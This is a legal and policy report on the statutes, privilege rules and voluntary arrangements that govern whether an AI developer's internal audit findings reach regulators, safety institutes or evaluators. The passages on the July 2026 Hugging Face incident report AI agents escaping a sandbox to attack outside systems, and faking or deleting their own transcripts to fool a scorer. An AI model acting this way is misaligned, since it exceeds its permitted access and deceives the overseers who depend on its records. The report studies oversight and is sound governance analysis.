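# Legal obstacles to reporting an AI developer's internal safety audit findings to outside bodies

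## Internal safety auditors and the outside bodies they might report to

An internal audit unit is a group of staff who test whether their company's controls work. They report to the board of directors and are independent of the managers who run the controls. Such units are standard at banks, listed companies and public bodies. At a company that builds advanced AI models, the controls include tests for dangerous capabilities, limits on who may use an unreleased model, and the approvals a model needs before release. A finding is the unit's written record that a control is missing or failing, or that staff do not follow it.

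A finding normally stays inside the company. Sending it to an outside body (a regulator, a government institute that tests AI models, or a private evaluator) involves several areas of law, including lawyers' confidentiality, trade secrets, directors' duties and securities. Most of the rules in these areas long predate audits of AI companies.

### What internal auditors do

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposed an internal audit unit for companies that build "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. He argued that other industries already have a tested way of finding out whether risk management works, and that AI developers should adopt it before inventing something new.

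"Internal audit" can loosely mean any check that a company's own people carry out, such as one engineer testing a colleague's model. In corporate governance, it has a technical sense: a specific function, outside senior management, that gives the board independent assurance about the company's risk management, control and governance processes. Schuett uses the term in this technical sense, as do the chapters that follow.

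The usual framework for dividing risk management roles is the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global association. The first line makes the product and has ultimate responsibility for managing its risks. The second line, typically a risk, security or compliance team, provides expertise to the first, monitors it and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, which runs no controls. If a new model needed a safety test, the auditors would not run it, but would check whether it took place, when, who signed off on it, and whether anyone used the model in the meantime.

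External auditors, who stand outside all three lines, are more independent than company staff but usually see less. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the outside checks that AI developers commission as narrow and technical. METR evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research looks for scheming and deception, and Irregular assesses skill at cyberattacks. The paper found little evidence that anyone outside checks a developer's governance or its compliance with its own safety framework. These evaluations also largely omit the risks of using a powerful model inside the company before release.

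Internal audit reports to the board because its findings are often about management. If the head of audit answered to the executive who decides when models ship, that executive could soften a finding, delay it or cut the unit's budget. Reporting directly to the board, usually to its audit committee, removes that control, at least formally. Schuett expects this to give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and of how well the company responds to them. He also concedes that audits add friction, that their value depends on how well the auditors spot bad practice, and that senior management can capture the unit. A captured unit will produce few findings worth reporting to outside bodies.

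Gomez and colleagues turned the proposal into a set of design choices. Auditors can examine the model (whether dangerous-capability tests reflect what it can do), the surrounding systems (whether the logs would show misuse) or governance (whether the right people approved the release with the right information). Model-level work gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it is expensive and goes out of date fastest. Governance-level work is cheap and lasts longer, but it can miss technical problems. As a warning, they cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but still left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

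They favor a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. A purely internal team can appear to lack independence, while full outsourcing means sharing the most sensitive material most widely. The mixed arrangement allows different levels of access. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. So even an evaluator that a company invites in may never see the document in which the company's own auditors recorded a problem.

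### The White House Accord and where its reporting line ends

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set it against a run of disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI about models that had reached beyond their test environments. The text itself, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", fills one page, with the signatures on another. Each company undertakes to set up four layers:

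1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this and receives the reports.

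The accord's numbering is easy to confuse with that of the Three Lines Model, because the accord's layer two does roughly the job of the model's third line. But the published wording doesn't say that the internal team is independent of management, only that its reports go to the board committee. The team must also ensure that problems get fixed, whereas auditors normally leave that to management and then check the result.

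The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and the White House published them on December 3. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee by then to review compliance. There is no deadline for the external auditors to complete any work. The December list describes the internal team's job as monitoring model safety, which sounds more like running a control than auditing one, so a company could plausibly meet the December 31 deadline with a team that Schuett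 would place in the second line.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, describes each layer of the accord, and the reporting line ends at the board committee, without reaching the government. The accord mentions people outside the companies, but never as recipients of findings. The signatories hope the four layers will give customers and the public confidence, agree to meet one another regularly to work on standards, and allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The December commitments don't add an outside recipient either. The roadmap is to be announced, but it concerns plans, and the compliance review is the board's responsibility.

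Another reporting channel has begun to form outside the accord. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told AI companies in October to report incidents. An incident is an event, such as a model breaking into someone's computer. An audit finding may concern a control that failed without any such event, and it is far from clear that a request for incidents would cover one.

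The accord also has no legal force of its own. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. The accord therefore gives an audit unit no duty to cite when it wants to report to the government, and no protection if it does. Europe's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar internal route. According to Gomez and colleagues, developers that sign it must assign responsibility for assessing their risk controls, and the results go to the board or an equivalent body. State and EU duties to report certain matters to authorities apply separately, under their own conditions.

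A recent case shows why it matters who ultimately receives an auditor's warnings. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those warnings reached executives, so the case supports having auditors report directly to the board at least as strongly as it supports having them report to the government. But a board can also set a warning aside, and under the accord nobody beyond the board would know.

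### The example finding

The following case is invented, and the later chapters return to it.

> A publicly traded AI developer in California has published a frontier AI framework, the document in which a large developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. In it, the company promises to complete a biological-risk evaluation before using any new model internally. The audit unit reviews 12 models and finds that staff used 3 of them internally before the evaluation was finished, and that one of those 3 later scored above the company's risk threshold.

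A biological-risk evaluation tests how far a model could help someone make a biological weapon. In Gomez and colleagues' terms, this is mostly a governance-level finding, because the company had a written rule that the evaluation come before internal use, and staff started using the model early in a quarter of the cases. The high score adds a model-level finding, which is that employees used a model that exceeded the company's own threshold for some period before anyone knew it did.

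The finding describes no injury, theft or attack. It also concerns internal use, which outside evaluators seldom examine, so the audit unit's report may be the only way anyone outside the company could learn of it. Auditors typically review high-risk areas once a year, so the early use could have happened many months before the board reads about it. Gomez and colleagues suggest unscheduled reviews for cases like this one, where a company skips a required safety sign-off, and estimate that a limited review would take six to eight weeks.

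Several details will matter in law. The company has public shareholders, so the finding may interest investors. The finding also contradicts a public promise the company made. And a full account of the score might give a malicious reader useful information about the model.

### Who might receive it

An enforcing regulator can usually demand documents and seek or impose penalties. If the developer hands over the example finding, the regulator may use it to open an investigation and later as evidence. Because of these powers, legislatures often attach safeguards to mandatory reports, such as confidentiality rules or limits on how an agency may use them. A company that volunteers a report cannot assume it will get the same safeguards.

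A safety institute is a government body that tests AI models but usually has no power to punish. The main examples are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. They work largely by agreement. The newsletter Superintelligence reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements with CAISI for evaluations before release, and that Microsoft had signed a parallel one with the British institute. A developer might find it easier to show the example finding to experts who cannot fine it. But the institute is part of the government, so public-records law may cover its files, and it may be able to pass the finding to an agency that can punish the developer unless a statute or an agreement prevents it. The developer may also struggle to argue later that it had no choice but to disclose the finding, because it came forward voluntarily.

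A private evaluator such as METR has no public powers, and its relationship with the developer rests mainly on contract. The contract can keep an audit finding confidential and give the developer a say over publication, but a court may still order the evaluator to disclose the finding in a lawsuit. A statute that protects disclosures to the government will not normally protect a disclosure to a private evaluator, however expert it is. Schuett counts METR as an external auditor but notes that METR regards itself as a research organization.

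Evaluators that companies hire under the accord are legally outsiders, but their reports go back to the company's board committee. Giving the example finding to such a firm would let another outside party see it, but would not necessarily make it more likely to reach the government.

An industry self-regulatory organization could also receive audit findings. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, may let the industry set one up for safety and security standards. Whether it would resemble a regulator or an evaluator would depend on whether it could discipline its members and what law backed it.

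### What kind of obstacle a rule creates

People can mean different things when they say "the law prevents" a company from sharing an audit report. A useful test is to ask what would happen if the whole board wanted to send the example finding to a safety institute.

Sometimes the board is not allowed to send the report, or can send only part of it. The report might contain classified information, or a supplier's secrets that the company has promised by contract to protect. The board can remove the protected passages or seek permission to disclose them. If a statute imposes the ban, only an exception in law will remove it entirely.

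More often the board may send the finding, but doing so creates legal risk for the company. If the company's lawyers directed the audit in order to give legal advice, for example, the report may fall under attorney-client privilege, the right to keep such communications out of legal proceedings. Showing the report to an outsider can forfeit that right, and shareholders who sue over the company's broken promise could then obtain it. The risk may be great enough that a careful director votes against sending the finding, even though no rule forbids it. The remedy for this kind of obstacle is to reduce the risk, for instance with a safe harbor, a rule that shields a company from liability if it meets stated conditions.

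In the remaining cases, reporting the finding would have little consequence for the company. Sensitive details could be removed, and no privilege would be at stake. Management can still decline because no law requires it to report, and it can cite the general confidentiality of company documents or the directors' freedom to judge what serves the business. A safe harbor would do little here, since management faces no serious liability for reporting, but a duty to report would change the outcome.

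A secrecy rule that leaves a company free to disclose its own information can effectively prohibit an auditor from doing so alone. A company that owns a trade secret may choose to disclose it, though it risks losing some of the secret's value. An auditor who sends the same document without the company's consent may be breaking an employment contract and, depending on the auditor's credentials, professional confidentiality rules.

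## Finding out what must already be reported, and by which route

Before debating whether to send a finding outside, the company has to check whether the law already determines the answer. The company *must* report if a statute, an official demand or a contract obliges it to. It *may* report if an outside body has a channel that can take the finding but the company is not required to use it. If the finding fits no existing channel, there is *no route*. The company can still write a letter, but without the forms, deadlines and confidentiality rules that come with a channel.

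It helps to sort individual facts rather than whole documents, because the same law can treat each fact differently. The example finding contains at least four facts: staff used three models early, this broke the company's framework, one model scored above the risk threshold, and some of the company's public statements may now be wrong.

### The reporting laws side by side

Three US states and the European Union have laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report on safety. The state laws are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). In Europe, the AI Act sets the duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show in other ways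 that it complies with the Act.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the California law as enacted. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the engrossed bill, an official text from before the governor's signature. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the same penalties and start dates for the signed law. METR's guide, updated in July 2026, summarizes the New York and European duties. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the European fine.

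| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers covered** | More than 10^26 computing operations to train a model; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California | More than 10^25 operations, with exceptions in both directions |
| **Deadline for incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
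| **If death or serious injury is imminent** | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, likewise | 24 hours, likewise | No separate deadline in METR's summary |
| **Usual recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general | European AI Office |
| **Other reports** | Summary of internal-use risk assessments every three months; public report with each new model | Similar to California | Similar to California, plus a yearly outside audit with a redacted report to the state | Safety framework; report on each model before its EU release |
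| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | Similar to California | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Start** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

These duties require reports of events, summaries of risk assessments and, in Illinois, the work of an outside auditor. None of them refers to the findings of an internal audit unit, so an internal finding reaches the authorities through them only if its contents fall into one of those categories.

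The example developer is in California, so SB 53 matters most. We assume that it earned more than $500 million last year and that all three models exceed the computing threshold, which applies to the total computing power used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning.

### Incident reports

California's 15-day duty depends on the term "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

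- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

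A risk is catastrophic if a single event could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The event must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or that escapes human control.

The example finding fits none of the four. The early use hurt nobody, no one stole any weights, and the auditors saw no deception by the models. The high score shows that one model might help someone build a weapon, but a dangerous capability alone is not an incident.

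The legislature narrowed this definition late in the bill's passage. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited certain categories to incidents that result in harm. As a result, if a thief copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was injured, the developer would normally have nothing to report to California, while a signatory of the European code would have to report the same theft within five days.

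In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source AI tools. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, also treated the attack as outside the law.

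That may be the right result, but KQED's reasons go further than the statute. The deception category doesn't require an injury, and its exception covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents working out how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, and small-scale faking in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and that this does not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could reasonably argue either side. If it is that unclear whether a real cyberattack on another company must be reported, an audit finding about late evaluations falls far short of the reporting threshold.

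Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed. The review scheduled in the statute may not help. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions of the models and companies covered by January 1, 2027, but its review need not cover the definition of an incident.

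In California, the reporting deadline starts to run when the developer discovers the incident. In Illinois, it starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If an auditor reading old logs finds an incident that everyone else missed, the company has arguably discovered it that day, not two months later when the audit unit presents its report to the board. The unit therefore needs a way to alert the company's lawyers before it finishes writing.

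### The quarterly summary and public statements

SB 53 has a separate channel for reporting risks that have not yet harmed anyone. A large developer that has assessed the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models inside the company must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of those assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if it notifies the office in writing.

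*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) explains that internal use deserves its own reports because companies typically use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic, for example, had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

This is the closest match for the example finding, but not a good one, because the audit unit recorded that other people had assessed catastrophic risk late and did not assess the risk itself. The biological-risk evaluation of the high-scoring model fits better, though the company could argue that testing what a model can do is different from assessing the risk that arises when staff use it. That argument seems weak for a model above the company's own threshold, so the company probably must report the score. It may not have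 to report the dates, because SB 53 does not list what a summary must contain, and a paragraph that gave the score without mentioning when staff started using the model might well comply.

Maheshwari and colleagues propose a fuller standard, meant to satisfy all of the California, New York and European rules. A developer would write a risk report arguing that internal use is safe whenever it begins using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. A company that did so would find it hard to overlook a missing biological evaluation. However, the statute does not require developers to follow the guide.

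SB 53 also does not prohibit the company from telling the state more in the summary than the law requires, such as that three evaluations finished late. The summary seems a better place for this than a separate letter, because the statute provides a confidential way to submit summaries and exempts them from public-records requests. That exemption does not clearly cover a letter about a broken framework.

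California also requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger the duty. If the company later releases the high-scoring model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took to fulfill its framework.

The finding then limits what the company can say. SB 53 forbids a large developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its own framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Before the audit, an executive who wrote that the company always finishes its biological evaluations before internal use could probably rely on that exception. Once the board has read the finding, nobody who knows of the finding can rely on the exception. The company must stop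 claiming that there were no lapses, though it does not have to announce them.

### A breach with a penalty and no duty to report it

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. The example company broke its framework, and therefore the law, by using three models before their evaluations were finished. The attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the statute does not require a developer to tell anyone that it has broken its framework, so the company has no duty under SB 53 to report this breach, the central fact in the example finding.

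Enforcement therefore depends on someone else noticing a violation. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI's latest model release had violated SB 53, and OpenAI rejected the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). That group could examine a public release, but nobody outside the example company could see that three models went into internal use too early.

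SB 53 does not define a violation, so it is unclear whether the three lapses would count as one violation or three. The attorney general would presumably argue for three, with a maximum penalty of $3 million, because the company promised to finish the evaluation before using *any* new model internally and broke that promise with each early start. The company would reply that a single control failure caused all three lapses. California's unfair competition law also sets penalties per violation, and courts decide how to count violations under that law case by case, so the company could not be sure of winning.

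Three breaches seems the better reading, since the duty is to comply with the framework and this framework contains a promise about each model. Counting by days is harder to defend because California's law sets no daily penalty for framework breaches, whereas Illinois's SB 315 sets one of $1,000 for operating without a current disclosure statement.

The total could be lower if any of the use ended before January 1, 2026, when the law took effect, or if any of the models fall below the computing threshold for a frontier model. The $1 million is also a maximum, and the amount depends on how severe the violation was. A court might impose little for the two models with unremarkable scores and much more for the one that scored above the threshold.

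Even a $3 million fine is at most 0.6% of the revenue of a company this size, so the fine alone would give a board little reason to keep the finding quiet. The board would have more reason to worry about what investors, other plaintiffs and other regulators could do with the same document.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois comes closest to requiring the company to reveal the example finding. Its SB 315 is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

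The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements. The report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. METR calls this a procedural audit because it checks whether a company followed its processes, not whether its models are safe. The example finding concerns a failure to follow those processes. Three early starts among 12 models would be hard to dismiss as immaterial, especially when one of the three scored above the threshold.

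SB 315 gives the outside auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work. It does not mention internal audit papers, but an auditor assessing a company's controls will want to read what the company's own auditors wrote about them. The developer can insist that the outside auditor read the papers on site, take no copies and keep them confidential, but it would struggle to justify withholding them entirely unless a privilege applies.

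The state receives less information than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted version on its website. The redacted version also goes to the emergency agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. Both authorities can request access to the report, but under the bill's text, the redactions would remain. Illinois would probably learn that the company had skipped evaluations, but it would not automatically receive the internal unit's account of how this happened. Because the audit is yearly, the state could learn of the lapses a year or more late.

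The penalties also rise faster than California's. If three lapses counted as three violations, the maximum would be $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others, or $7 million in total. That total assumes that violations found in the same audit can count as "subsequent" ones, which is unclear from the text.

New York has no comparable audit requirement. METR describes New York's RAISE Act as similar to SB 53, but requiring more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports. From 2027, New York will probably treat the example finding much as California does.

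### The European reports

Under the European code, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. These reports must include a root-cause analysis, where an internal auditor's work would be most useful. The example finding involves none of these harms, so none of these deadlines apply to it.

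The report on each model is more relevant. Before a signatory puts a high-risk general-purpose model on the EU market, it must send the AI Office a document that describes how it identified, analyzed and reduced the risks, and why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. If the high-scoring model will be released in the EU, the document should include its biological score. A description of the evaluation process that left out the early use could mislead the office, although METR's summary does not list past lapses among the required contents.

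The AI Act may not cover the other two models, because its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Maheshwari and colleagues read the code as requiring reports on internal use as well. Even so, a company could argue that the Act does not apply to a model it never released.

### When an authority demands the documents

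An authority can make disclosure mandatory by demanding the document, even where disclosure was optional or had no reporting route. SB 53 has the Office of Emergency Services receive and review reports, but doesn't give it the power to order a developer to hand over its files. The attorney general's investigative powers come from other California law.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. His office announced the subpoena on October 1, a day after serving it (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Duball wrote in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that it sought more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. A coalition of state attorneys general had also demanded information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney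 General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

In mid-November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If so, the state had obtained hardly any internal documents, because everything on that list had already gone to someone outside the company. The complaint reports one substantial admission, that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

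These are one side's allegations, but they show how slowly compelled disclosure can work, even for a large and determined state. They also show that an attorney general is interested in the kind of failure an internal audit unit exists to document, since the complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with its own internal policies. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, so a developer that has met every SB 53 deadline can still face a demand for its audit papers.

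A subpoena for records of compliance with the framework would clearly cover the example finding. The company would have to produce the report, negotiate a narrower request, or give a legal reason for withholding it, most likely privilege. But the state would first need some reason to ask, such as the public cyberattack in OpenAI's case, and it has none in the example.

The European AI Office needs less reason to request information. Under the AI Act, it can request the documentation that developers must keep and any further information it needs to check compliance, and it can seek access to a model to evaluate it. Incomplete or misleading answers can lead to a fine. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes the European Commission's guidelines, which warn that developers outside the code may receive more such requests because the office will know less about how they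 comply. A request to a developer inside or outside the code could cover an internal audit report if the report bears on duties under the Act.

### When the company lets outsiders in

When outside researchers visit a company under an agreement, the two sides decide what the researchers may see and publish. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a well-documented example. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August 2026. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments.

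OpenAI set the scope of the researchers' review, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. METR gives the agreed window as June 26 to July 13, but says that virtually all the transcripts it reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also excluded OpenAI's investigation process and its plans for fixing the problems, which would normally include an internal auditor's papers. The researchers could reconstruct in detail what the agents did, but their job did not include finding out which of OpenAI's controls had failed the company's own tests beforehand.

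OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the researchers to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while their private report had more than 100. But METR could publish a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description, and it wrote that OpenAI had not. The researchers also had some influence during the work. Their visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to provide a more complete set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps.

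METR acknowledges the weakness of such an arrangement. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and they say this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* drew on METR's work and on advice from the security company CrowdStrike, but METR did not see that document before publication and had no mandate to check it.

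Later agreements are longer-term. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that six METR staff would receive access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

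Neither arrangement gives outsiders a right to read internal audit reports. At OpenAI, the agreed scope would have to include them. Employee-like access at Anthropic might include them, but most employees of a large company never see what the audit unit sends to the board. That access could still expose a lapse like the one in the example, because a visitor who can look up when staff started using a model and when its biological evaluation ended can compare the two dates without the auditors' help. An evaluator with access only to the model can't make that comparison.

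Safety institutes are mostly in that weaker position, because their agreements with developers concern evaluations before release. An institute might find the same dangerous capability as the company's own evaluation, perhaps sooner, but testing the model would not show that staff had already been using it. Any power to redact, delay or block the results depends on the individual agreement, and access to audit papers would too.

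An executive order of June 2026 called for a further voluntary framework, under which the US government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Participation may not be fully voluntary. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) described the result as licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell who controls the results or whether developers hand over internal records along with their models. Access shortly before release would also come too late to prevent the early use in the example.

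A federal agreement could narrow a state reporting duty. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a testing agreement counted as such a contract and required the developer to keep certain results secret, the company could argue that it no longer has to include them in its quarterly summary to California. Its lawyers should therefore read any agreement with CAISI before deciding that a finding, or part of one, must be reported.

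## Deciding whether lawyers should direct the audit

Whether the company could withhold the example finding from a subpoena depends largely on who directed the audit. If the audit unit works by itself, its report is an ordinary business record that attorney-client privilege doesn't cover, so the board has no privilege to lose by sending it to an outside body. If lawyers direct the audit, the privilege may cover the report, but disclosing the report can forfeit the privilege, which gives the company a reason not to share it voluntarily.

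For a routine safety audit, the company should usually leave the auditors in charge. The protection that lawyers would add is doubtful, especially in California, and the precautions that strengthen it make the audit less useful. Once the auditors have found something, the company needs lawyers to advise on what it must do about it.

### What the privilege covers

According to *Attorney-Client Privilege Considerations in Corporate Internal Investigations and Audits* (Diamant, Day and colleagues, 2025), attorney-client privilege covers only communications between a client and a lawyer that are made to obtain or give legal advice and that both keep confidential. An audit doesn't meet these requirements by default, however sensitive its subject. Copying a lawyer into an email generally doesn't make it privileged either if the lawyer takes no part in the discussion.

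The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), which began with an audit finding. Outside accountants examining a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, discovered payments to foreign officials and told Upjohn's general counsel. He and outside lawyers sent a questionnaire to the company's foreign managers, then interviewed them and about 33 other employees. Upjohn voluntarily submitted a report disclosing some of the payments to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and gave a copy to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS then demanded the completed questionnaires and the interview notes.

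The Court held that the privilege protected the employees' answers. A lower court had limited it to people senior enough to direct the company's response to legal advice, but the justices reasoned that lawyers often need facts that only junior and middle-ranking staff know. Employees did not have to reveal what they had told the lawyers, but the privilege did not cover the underlying facts, so the tax authorities could ask employees what they knew. They had already interviewed about 25 of them.

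Litigants sometimes take this distinction too far. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a Colorado case in which a former deputy sheriff sued over her employer's response to her hearing disability. She relied on the distinction to seek notes by the county's lawyer, who had investigated her claim. The law firm regards this as a misreading. A fact does not become secret when someone tells it to a lawyer, but that does not entitle the other side to the lawyer's notes.

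In the example, the dates on which staff started using the three models are therefore never privileged, whoever writes them down. A plaintiff could seek them by requesting the access logs or questioning an engineer under oath. At most, the privilege could cover a report to the lawyers that lists the three lapses together. That protection would still help the company, because outsiders who don't suspect a lapse may never ask for the dates.

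### Audits with both a legal and a business purpose

The board uses the example audit to find out whether a safety control works, which is a business purpose. But SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework, so the audit also shows whether the company obeyed the law. The company's lawyers could say they needed the results to advise it. Federal courts disagree about how important the legal purpose has to be for privilege to apply.

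The most generous test for attorney-client privilege comes from the D.C. Circuit's *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014). Harry Barko, who had worked for the defense contractor KBR, alleged fraud on military contracts in Iraq and asked for the files of its internal investigation. The trial judge ordered KBR to hand them over, reasoning that it had investigated to comply with regulations and company policy rather than to obtain legal advice. The appeals court reversed, holding that the privilege applies if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of an investigation, even one that a regulation requires. It also protected interviews by non-lawyers, because KBR's legal department had directed them. Safety auditors working for a general counsel could make a similar argument, though Diamant and colleagues say that no other circuit has gone as far in protecting the work of non-lawyers.

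California's federal courts follow a stricter test, from the Ninth Circuit's *In re Grand Jury* (2022), under which the privilege depends on the primary purpose of the communication. A company and a law firm had refused to give a grand jury documents that mixed legal and tax advice. The court upheld contempt orders against both because the trial judge had found that legal advice was not the main purpose. It saw merit in the D.C. Circuit's reasoning but left open whether to adopt it, saying the difference would matter only in truly close cases, such as when the legal purpose is just as significant as the non-legal one.

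Diamant and colleagues summarize the Ninth Circuit's rule as allowing only one primary purpose. A cautious company should plan on that basis, even though the court has not settled the point. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision and heard argument on January 9, 2023, according to Ballotpedia's *In re Grand Jury*, but dismissed the case two weeks later without deciding it.

Under the Ninth Circuit's test, a claim of privilege over the example audit would probably fail, even if the general counsel's name were on the audit plan. The audit unit exists to tell the board whether controls work, and it would do the same work if no lawyer read the report.

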